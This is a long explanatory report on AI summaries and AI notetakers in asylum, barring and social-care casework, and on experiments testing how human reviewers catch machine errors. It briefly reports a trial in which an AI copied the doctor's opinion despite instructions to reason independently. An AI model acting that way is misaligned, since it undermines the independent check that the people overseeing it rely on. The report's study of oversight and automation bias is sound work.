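The Home Office's own analysis put the satisfactory share at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. The summary tool can't have caused much of this, because only 6 of the 252 officials who answered the inspectorate's survey had used it.

The true share of wrong decisions may be higher than 6%. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 (79%) were made without enough evidence. Tuckett describes these 37 as likely to be incorrect but cautions that this was one limited exercise. The sample was small and covered only grants, so the results don't apply to all decisions. But the gap between 6% and 79% is another reason to doubt that the Home Office's routine checks could have detected a modest effect of the tool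 in the pilots.

Officials reading a transcript without AI are therefore not a reliable standard for judging a summary. In Colorado, teams made better decisions when they had a risk score as well as the records, and a good summary might similarly help an official pull together facts scattered over 50 pages. A fair test would count how many important facts officials miss with and without the tool. A summary that omits something in one case out of five could still be an improvement if officials working without it miss things more often than that, and if those who use it still read the transcript.

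However, some causes of bad decisions arise in the interview itself, and no summary can correct them. Inspectors found interviews in which officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. If nobody asked an applicant what happened after her first arrest, neither the summary nor the transcript will contain the answer. In the inspectorate's survey, more than three-quarters of officials disagreed that two hours was long enough for a thorough interview.

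Officials may also have little chance to use the saved time for checking. Only 26% said they regularly met their targets, and 84% thought senior managers cared more about the quantity than the quality of their work. An official who is behind on her target will probably use the extra 23 minutes for the next case. The duty to read everything does little to counter this pressure, since the Home Office aims to check only 2% of decisions. Norris said these checks include whether the official considered all the documents, but a reviewer who sees only the finished decision can't easily tell whether the official read the transcript or a good summary of it.

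So far there is no sign that the time the tool saved in the pilots has led to more decisions. EIN reports Open Rights Group's calculation that the monthly average number of decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. This is poor evidence against the tool, because staff numbers and the mix of cases could have changed, and the 23 minutes saved is a small part of a case that includes an interview of about two hours.

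Tuckett's inspectors found that some officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT without permission, and inappropriately, in interviews and decision letters. This supports the Home Office's case, because an approved tool that specialists can monitor is probably safer than a chatbot that officials use in secret. But the finding also makes it risky to assume that every official obeys the instruction to read the whole transcript.

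The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, the chief inspector's office is choosing its inspections for next year and has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools, but has not confirmed that it will investigate them.

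## AI summaries and notes in social care records

To find out what a summary leaves out, someone has to know what the original contained. The Home Office's checks did not count the facts missing from its asylum summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes a way to detect missing facts in summaries of English care records. Language models summarised two versions of each record, identical except for the person's gender. Any detail that appeared in only one summary was in both versions of the record, so the other summary had left it out.

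### One set of needs, written up for a man and for a woman

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, started with descriptions of older people's care needs, each 200 to 500 words long, that social workers in a London borough had written between 2010 and 2020. A language model changed the gender in each one. For example, Mrs Smith, 87, who could not get around her one-bedroom flat alone, became an otherwise identical Mr Smith. Rickman discarded descriptions that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentence and word counts no longer matched, which left 617 pairs.

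Four models summarised both versions under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. BART and T5, both from 2019, served as a benchmark. The other two models, from 2024, were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. Rickman then counted how many words in the summaries related to health and other themes.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
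| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Chance could easily explain the differences for Llama 3, but not those for Gemma. Gemma's summaries also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man who lived alone was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. The woman with the same record was described as "independent and able to maintain her personal care", despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after he went into hospital following a fall. The woman's summary described the same illnesses as "subsequent health complications".

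Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term appeared in a summary but not in the original. The gap therefore came mainly from details that Gemma left out for women, rather than details it made up.

A caseworker reading one of these summaries could not notice the bias. Gemma averaged roughly 3.9 words about physical health in a woman's summary and 4.1 in a man's, a difference of one word in every five or six summaries. The sentence about health complications is true and reads like an ordinary summary. If the caseworker opened the file, she would find the delirium, but she still could not tell that the summary would have mentioned it for a man, because every summary leaves something out.

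Reading the file would therefore help this woman, but it would not show the council the pattern. To find it, the council would have to run a test like Rickman's, preferably before buying the tool. Rickman has published the code for the test.

It is unclear how much harm such a bias would do. Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed how much care anyone received, and the average difference is much smaller than the examples suggest. A social worker who meets Mrs Smith will see for herself how well she copes, although Rickman thinks it optimistic to expect this to undo the first impression completely. But real care files can span decades, so a model can leave out far more from a long file than from a 500-word description.

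Both newer models are also small and more than two years old, so the results can't show whether the tools councils use today are biased. They do show that two models released in the same year can differ on the same task. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a 2026 commentary, concludes that choosing a model is a clinical decision. That seems right, but the commentary also describes Gemma as recasting women's physical problems as emotional ones, which doesn't fit Rickman's counts. Gemma used more mental health words for men, while BART used "emotional" 33 times about women and 6 times about men.

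### A summary on every barring referral

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British government body, keeps lists of almost 110,000 people who are barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. When an employer removes someone from such work for harming a child, the law generally requires the employer to refer the case to the DBS, where a triage caseworker reviews it first. The referral proceeds only if it meets the criteria for an initial assessment, according to DBS guidance.

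In October 2026 the DBS published an official record of an AI tool that summarises these referrals. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. The tool produces a PDF of the main points in the evidence, each linked to its source document. The PDF is attached automatically when the caseworker first opens the case. The tool uses three models hosted on Amazon's cloud service. One searches the documents for relevant passages, another writes captions for images, and a third writes the summary.

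The record lists "undue reliance" on the summaries as a risk. The DBS responds with training, guidance, oversight by managers, quality checks and "mandatory review of source material". Illingworth objects that these remedies amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair to the quality checks, which could catch some mistakes if the checkers read the evidence themselves. But protection against undue reliance depends mostly on the requirement to review the sources.

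Caseworkers may well have time to comply with the rule. About 16 of them handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, which is 75 each, or three or four per working day. If they did nothing else, they would have about two hours per case. The DBS limited its early test cases to 60 pages, which would take an hour to read at 250 words per page and 250 words per minute. Longer referrals, video evidence and other duties would make this harder, but the rule is much more realistic here than in Poland, where counsellors had five minutes per interview.

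The published rule covers whether caseworkers review the evidence but not when. Since the summary is available as soon as they open the case, many will presumably start with it. The DBS is stricter about what it accepts from employers. In *How to make a good quality barring referral*, it asks them for witness statements that are first-hand accounts, "not summary".

### Why a source link does not reveal a missing fact

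Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant to the DBS and sends 40 pages of evidence. On page 6, a colleague describes him shouting at a pupil. On page 31, another colleague reports that the assistant has been sending a pupil private messages late at night. An AI summary of the evidence gets the shouting incident wrong and omits the messages.

| In the evidence | In the summary | What the source link does |
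|---|---|---|
| Page 6: he shouted at a pupil | He hit a pupil | Takes the caseworker to page 6, where she can see the mistake |
| Page 31: he sent a pupil messages at night | Nothing | There is no link, because there is no statement to attach it to |

A caseworker who follows the first link will find the false statement in seconds. She could then follow every other link, find that each statement matches its source, and still know nothing about the messages. If the links lead to 12 of the 40 pages, she has, on a generous reading of the rule, reviewed source material as required, but she has not seen the other 28. She might even feel more confident than if there had been no links, because everything else she checked was correct.

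If the report about the messages were also on page 6, she might happen to notice it while checking the shouting. The DBS could improve her chances by listing the pages that the summary does not cite, so she would know where to look for anything it had missed.

The tool's automatic checks have the same gap. According to the DBS, they test whether each statement follows from the evidence and stays close to the retrieved passages. As Illingworth points out, they don't test whether the search retrieved the right passages. If the search missed page 31, the summary would leave out the messages and still pass both checks.

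A missing fact is also less likely to come to light later. Before the DBS bars anyone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to reply. The teaching assistant would object to a claim that he had hit a child. But if the caseworker closes the case because she doesn't know about the messages, he has no reason to complain, and the colleague who reported them may never see the summary.

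The DBS has published no figure for how often the summaries are wrong or incomplete. Before the launch, it tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real cases. Even if someone had compared all 140 summaries with the full evidence and found no important omission, the true rate of such omissions could still be about 2%. At that rate, 24 referrals a month would have a summary that lacked something important. Each caseworker would get one about every three weeks. In between, they would read dozens of files that added nothing important to the summary, and they could easily conclude that the reading was a waste of time.

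The DBS also has not published how often caseworkers overlooked important facts before they had summaries. The summary may be a useful second check for someone who actually reads the whole file.

### When the machine writes the record

The DBS caseworker can find a missing fact by reading all the evidence, but this may not work when software has written the evidence. Many British social workers now use AI transcription tools that record a conversation with a client and turn it into a case note, an assessment or a list of actions. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Later workers rely on the note as the record, and unless the council keeps the audio, they may have nothing earlier to compare it with.

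Councils have good reasons to want these tools. Parker says that social workers spend only about 20% of their week in direct contact with the people they support. Paperwork is a large enough problem that the Department for Education set up a group, NWAG, to reduce unnecessary workload. NWAG reviewed the technology in *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research organisation where Parker works, published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed people in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, says in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of an online seminar, that they conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers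 who had used the tools, and some with managers and technical experts.

The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Several could now finish work on time or had stopped working at weekends. They also said they listened better because they were not taking notes. One had more time to message children and ask about their day at school, beyond the contact the law required. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, one says of the tool, "I can't imagine doing my job without it."

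Dumfries and Galloway, a council in south-west Scotland, reports even larger savings. Stephen Morgan, its director of social work, told the same seminar that staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week. An earlier review there had found that children's social workers spent about a third of their time on administration and worked nine hours a week more than their contracts required. A third of a 45-hour week is 15 hours, so saving nine hours would mean eliminating 60% of the administrative work. Nine hours is therefore more likely to be what the staff who benefited most saved than a typical result. The council plans to repeat the review after a full year, which should give a better estimate. Morgan did not mention a comparison group, which the asylum pilots had.

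Morgan does not want the time to go into larger caseloads. Elsewhere, a manager who spoke to the Ada researchers wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A second visit would take time that the social worker could have spent checking the note from the first.

### Checking a note against memory

Some of the notes contained serious errors. One social worker found that the tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had never mentioned suicidal thoughts. Another said the output was often "gibberish". These mistakes are known because somebody noticed them. In a third example, nobody had proofread the note properly, and a child's file ended up containing wrong names or an irrelevant conversation about someone's cat.

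Some people told the researchers that they spent a few minutes checking, while others spent hours, according to Parker. CASCAIDr describes staff who checked for an hour and others who skimmed the text and pasted it into the case system. A long assessment takes more checking than a phone call, which may explain part of the range. But Parker says it is unclear how much checking is enough, and employers have left social workers to decide this for themselves. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* notes, quoting the study, that staff bear full responsibility for the result even though they differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Green's warning that an agency can blame the person who checks a faulty tool applies here too.

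The social worker heard the conversation before the software produced any text, so she can reject a false mention of suicide without consulting any document. Her position is like that of asylum officials who interview an applicant and then decide the claim.

Memory is much less help in noticing a missing fact. A social worker who reads a smooth account of a visit two days later may agree with every sentence and not think of the bruise that the child briefly mentioned. A machine's output can also add to what people recall, as it did for the airline pilots who "remembered" evidence of a fire that had never been there. The social worker also no longer takes notes during the visit. This lets her pay attention to the child, but it removes the only independent record she could have used to check the tool's version.

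Tests in health care suggest that missing facts are a more common problem than invented ones. *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* describes an audit of 20 AI notetaking tools for doctors, all approved by the Canadian province of Ontario, that used two simulated doctor-patient conversations. Nine of the tools invented information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Rickman also found omissions more widespread than inventions. With only two conversations, the audit can't show how often each tool fails, and a home visit differs from a medical appointment.

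Parker adds that a slight, persistent gender bias would be harder for a social worker to spot than a false statement. A social worker who has visited Mrs Smith can check a note about her against what they saw, but they can't see how the AI would have described a man in the same circumstances.

Once the note is in the file, the next reader can't check it. In another invented example, an elderly man tells his social worker that he "can't go on like this" with the stairs, and the tool records suicidal thoughts. The social worker is tired and approves the note. A year later, a colleague who has never met him reads in an AI summary of his file that he has been suicidal. She follows the source link to the note, which matches the summary exactly. Following the link is all the safeguard requires, and doing so has made her more confident in a false claim.

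In Allegheny County, staff could often correct for wrong scores because the database still held the right history. Here the error is in the history. Losses can also add up from one stage to the next. If AI notes contain 95% of the important facts from a set of visits, and a summary of the notes keeps 90% of those, someone who reads only the summary learns about 86% of what happened. Someone who reads the whole file learns 95%, and further reading will not recover the rest. (These percentages are also invented.)

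In Dumfries and Galloway, staff have to edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the case system. Managers then do an extra check, partly to make sure the records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This may improve the writing, which some social workers in the Ada study found too academic and formal. But a manager who was not at the visit can't tell whether a well-written paragraph is true.

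### A court report in Victoria

In one Australian case, a reader noticed that AI had probably written a document, but only after the child protection agency had filed it in court. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by Victoria's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes how a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write the document. It was a report for the Children's Court on the risks to a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences.

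The agency had received information that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. In the report, the doll counted in the parents' favour, as evidence that they had given the child "age-appropriate toys". About a week after the agency submitted the report, one of its legal officers reviewed it before another hearing and found deficiencies that suggested a chatbot had written parts of it. The errors did not change what the agency or the court decided.

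This was an error of commission with potentially terrible consequences. The correct information was available, and the worker was supposed to be writing an expert analysis of it. The report's sentence about the toys included a real doll but got its significance backward, so the error was neither a pure invention nor a missing fact in the usual sense. Anyone who knew the case should have seen the mistake at once.

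ChatGPT was much weaker in 2023 than it is now, and a current model given all the facts might not make this mistake. But if the worker mentioned the doll without explaining what the father had done with it, even a very good model could have listed it among the child's toys.

The legal officer had clues in the report's style. OVIC found awkward sentence structure and language that did not fit the agency's training and guidelines. Newer models write better, so their false statements are less likely to stand out by style, and a reviewer would have to know the facts to catch them.

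Staff may have used ChatGPT in other cases too. The agency reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and identified 100 with signs of its use, though such signs are not proof. Almost 900 employees of the wider department, about 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. OVIC found that the department had given staff no rules or training specific to such tools. It ordered the department to prohibit child protection staff from using these tools and to block access to a list of them until November 2026.

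The ban addressed privacy as well as accuracy, because the worker had sent the family's details to an overseas company. These problems do not justify banning every AI notetaker. An approved tool that works from a recording of a visit can at least draw on the family's own words, and the employer can find out who is using it.

### Human records are selective too

Criticism of machine-written notes can make notes written by caseworkers seem more reliable than they were. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) compared two records that caseworkers in the US state of Washington made of the same families when investigating reports of child maltreatment: case notes in their own words, and scores on a standard form, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model. For the comparison, Saxena and colleagues used data from an earlier project that had turned the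 concerns in the notes from 2,000 of these cases into numbers.

| Concern described in the notes | Share of those cases scored "No Risk" on the form |
|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% |
| Medical evidence of physical injury | 9.5% |

In almost a third of the cases in which a caseworker's notes described an unsafe home, the same caseworker's form did not record this. Conversely, where the notes explicitly indicated no concern about a child's ability to protect themselves, the form showed at least a moderate risk in 45% of cases.

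These rates measure disagreement between the form and the notes rather than error, because nobody knows which account was right, and sometimes both were. A caseworker might score a case as high risk on the form because someone had sexually abused the child, but write in the notes that the child was now safe because the mother had acted to protect the child. Circumstances could also change between the two entries, or the caseworker could forget something. Some of the gap may come from how the earlier researchers turned free text into numbers.

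Still, the comparison shows that "read the original records" is a less straightforward instruction than it sounds, because reading only the form would give a different picture of many of these families than reading only the notes. A statistical model usually has only the scores. A language model can use both sources, and a good summary could point out that the notes describe a dangerous house while the form records no problem with it, whereas a poor summary would repeat whichever source the model retrieved.

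Human records can also carry the writer's opinion of the family. When Saxena and colleagues tried to predict the overall risk rating from the rest of the form, the parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors. Each additional point on that item raised the odds of a worse rating by about 50%. Uncooperative parents may be more dangerous, but a mother can also seem hostile because she is afraid of losing her children.

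An AI note made from a recording could improve on this. Some social workers in the Ada study said the tools captured information they might otherwise have forgotten, and Parker accepts that the notes may be at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker. There are few independent evaluations that could settle whether AI notes are better.

One practical advantage of having a person choose what to record is that they may be able to explain what they left out. If a note about a home visit doesn't mention the state of the kitchen, a colleague can ring the social worker who wrote it, who may remember that it was clean or admit that they never went in. A social worker who quickly skimmed and approved a note written by a tool may be unable to explain the omission.

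A council could compare social workers' own notes with the tool's notes. With the families' consent, it could keep the recordings of a sample of visits and have the social worker write a note of each visit before seeing the tool's version. Someone else could then list the important facts in each recording and count how many were missing from each note. They could also count how many were still missing from the tool's note after the social worker had checked it. Things the social worker saw but nobody mentioned, such as a bruise or an empty fridge, would need a separate count because an audio recording does not capture them.

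## Tests of screen design: order, links to sources and required checks

An agency can change its caseworkers' screens to try to help them notice machine errors. It can hide a summary until the caseworker has recorded her own view, show the file beside the summary, require some action before she accepts the output, or add a warning. Researchers have tested all these ideas in controlled experiments, but mostly with doctors or volunteers recruited online.

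### Requiring a step before the answer appears

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early experiment in which 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient, which was clearly visible in the photograph.

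Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call these steps "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI shown after a required step |
|---|---|---|---|
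| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no AI | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The required steps reduced automation bias, but when the AI was wrong, people who had to complete a step still did much worse than people who had no AI. The effects of the three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a 30-second delay.

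Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a drop in accuracy on the correct suggestions must have cancelled most of the gain on the wrong ones. The published averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw a correct suggestion at once, and 67% when they had to complete a step first. That drop is small, but it applies to three meals out of four. If the AI had been wrong for only one meal in ten and people had behaved the same way, the required steps would have lowered their overall accuracy.

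Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than those who don't. The experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to form the habit of completing the step without thinking. A caseworker who has to tick "I have read the file" 12 times a day could develop that habit over time.

### Recording a judgment first

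In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when experts see an AI's conclusions. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's conclusions and could revise it.

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Own diagnosis first |
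|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Correct overall | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

(*Only findings on which experts seldom disagree.)

Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's answer were less influenced by it, whether it was right or wrong. The AI alone was correct 94% of the time, so in this case being less influenced did not make them more accurate. The differences are small, and with 19 people some could easily be due to chance.

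Like the Douglas County teams, the radiologists who judged first rarely reconsidered. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. This supports the suspicion that committing to a view protects people from bad advice partly by making them less receptive to advice in general.

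Average times were almost the same in both groups, so judging first did not seem to take longer. But a radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, whereas a summary is meant to save a caseworker some of the reading.

In a newer trial of a language model with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and Chen compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with doctors who gave theirs first. In both groups, the AI then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the doctor did, and 75% for doctors who used their usual resources. These overall figures don't show how often doctors followed the AI when it was wrong.

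Asking the person first also caused a problem in the trial. The AI could see the doctor's opinion and tended to copy it, despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. An agency that records a caseworker's first judgment should therefore keep it out of the material it gives to the AI, because the AI may repeat that judgment and the caseworker may mistake it for an independent opinion.

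### Summaries, source links and the full text

No published study in social services appears to have compared caseworkers who see only a summary with caseworkers who see the same summary beside the record. The Home Office pilots compared officials with and without a summary, and both groups had the transcript.

Research on reading gives some reason to expect a difference. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of such research, describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. They suggest that the summaries left out important details. Showing the record next to the summary might help simply by making the summary easier to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a machine more when its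 output is harder to verify.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype for lawyers that shows a witness's testimony beside the summary and highlights the passages that support it. The prototype also lists facts that the summary could add. This list can alert lawyers to omissions, whereas ordinary source links lead only to what the summary already mentions. But the list must contain the missing fact, and the design still needs a test of how many omissions lawyers catch with it.

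The evidence on source links is better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to three web pages, or both. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones.

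| Share who gave the same answer as the AI | No links | Source links |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, no explanation | 78% | 68% |
| AI wrong, with explanation | 83% | 77% |
| AI right, no explanation | 67% | 73% |
| AI right, with explanation | 78% | 80% |

Links made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more likely to follow right ones, a better result than the required steps produced in the meal experiment. People also took longer with links. When a wrong answer had no explanation, they spent an average of 83 seconds with links and 53 seconds without them.

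Most people didn't use the links, though. Click logs showed that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Links also made people more confident in their answers, including when the AI was wrong, so a link can give false reassurance to people who never open it.

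People seem to check even less in everyday use. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found the most checking with ChatGPT, where users clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on one of its sources. These rates can't predict what caseworkers do, because someone looking up a recipe has much less reason to check than an official deciding an asylum claim. But an agency whose summaries contain links can easily count how often its caseworkers click them.

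Experiments in medicine show that how well reviewers catch errors depends heavily on the kind of error. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test in which Biro and colleagues had 20 doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, a catch rate of about 25% to 35%.

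Human review worked much better on notes that doctors had dictated to speech recognition software, where it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of AI notetaking in health care. In another trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists spotted most of the significant facts that an AI had invented, including assumptions about a patient's sex. These errors are easier to notice than bad advice in a fluent reply, because a misheard word or the wrong sex often looks odd on the page. *For the record* also notes that omissions can be especially hard to detect.

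This matters for casework because an error in a family's summary is more likely to resemble the fluent reply. Doctors are also trained to expect certain details in a note, such as a dose or a list of allergies. A summary of a family's history has no standard contents, so a caseworker would find it harder to notice that it omits the former partner.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations, which agencies often ask AI suppliers to provide, can make wrong answers more convincing. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, adding an explanation raised agreement with the AI's wrong answers from 78% to 83% without links to sources, and from 68% to 77% with them. It also raised agreement with right answers, so people were responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its quality.

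Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. One self-contradictory answer put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made while carrying it out. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An agency that surveyed its staff about such a screen would probably overestimate how well it worked.

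The evidence on warnings is more encouraging. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made non-experts less likely to absorb an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. This fits Skitka's experiment, in which explaining automation bias to participants reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A warning on a summary may make a caseworker question what the summary says without helping her notice what is missing from it.

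Longer training does not eliminate automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about invented patients. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

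### When the machine is seldom wrong

In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than an agency would tolerate. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of the drafts, the meal AI failed 25% of the time, and the AI with source links got half of its answers wrong. People may check differently when errors are rare.

Caseworkers have less to gain from checking summaries when fewer of them are wrong. Suppose reading a file takes 20 minutes and reveals 60% of the errors in its summary. A caseworker would spend under 3 hours reading for each error she finds if one summary in five is wrong, but almost 28 hours if one in 50 is wrong.

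People also detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for it longer, according to a long line of research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). The image labellers mentioned earlier followed this pattern.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 Los Angeles caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. Thirty-one worked alone, and the rest saw suggestions from simulated chatbots of varying accuracy.

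| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. On easy questions, 75% of caseworkers working alone answered correctly, but only about 30% did after a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35% of the hardest questions wrong, because they rejected correct suggestions. They took almost the same time per question with suggestions as without, at 37 and 38 seconds.

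Agreement probably stayed level because caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did relax when they had a better AI, knew how good it was. People may therefore check less only once they learn that errors are rare. Nobody could learn that from 45 questions, but a caseworker who uses the same tool for a year will form an impression of how reliable it is.

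Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so their experiment can't show whether access to the rules would have prevented the errors. They are now studying whether quotations from the policy documents make caseworkers more accurate.

One way to keep people checking a system is to expose them to some of its errors. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites earlier research in which people who had seen a system make errors in training checked it more afterwards. The Berlin experiments had the same result. An agency could regularly give staff practice files containing deliberate errors and then show them what they had missed, as long as it kept these errors out of real cases.

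### A test an agency could run

Agencies could use the same practice files to find out which screen works best. They often have to guess how many errors their staff catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food assistance payments, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. If they correct only 60%, fewer US jurisdictions reduce their error rates to the target.

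Colorado's labour department has shown that an agency can run a controlled experiment with its own staff. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the department to test an AI tool that suggests questions for people claiming unemployment benefit and their former employers. Adjudicators handled past claims inside the agency's secure system, with or without the tool, while the researchers recorded their time and their edits. Staff liked the tool, and their results with it were much better than those in the historical records. But adjudicators in the trial who worked without it did equally well, so the improvement had some other cause. Without this comparison group, the department would have credited the improvement to the AI.

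To test summaries, the agency would take closed cases and remove the names. Experienced staff would agree on the important facts in each file, make sure the AI summary included them, and then plant an error in one summary out of ten. Some errors would be false statements and others would be omissions, such as leaving out the health visitor's note about the former partner. It would have to be clear from the file that each one was an error.

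The agency would then randomly assign caseworkers to different screens. One group might have to click from the summary to the file, while another sees both side by side. Software would log which pages each person opened, when, and for how long. Each caseworker would write a short decision with reasons, and an error would count as caught only if the decision relied on the correct fact. The log alone is not enough, because people can feel confident after inadequate checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising an AI programmer, participants often did so after checks that could not have revealed the defect.

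The agency would also need to count the correct statements that caseworkers wrongly changed and record how long they took. Another group, given only the file, would provide a baseline. Each group should have a similar mix of new and experienced staff, because experience can greatly affect the results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions reduced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

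The number of seeded errors depends on how small a difference the agency wants to detect. Suppose caseworkers catch 60% of errors with one screen and 75% with the other. The usual formula for the number of seeded files needed for each screen is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a and b are the two catch rates, 0.60 and 0.75, and p is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% probability of detecting the difference if it exists. The result is (1.298 + 0.549)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 152 seeded files per screen. Detecting a difference between 60% and 65% would take nearly 1,500 files per screen.

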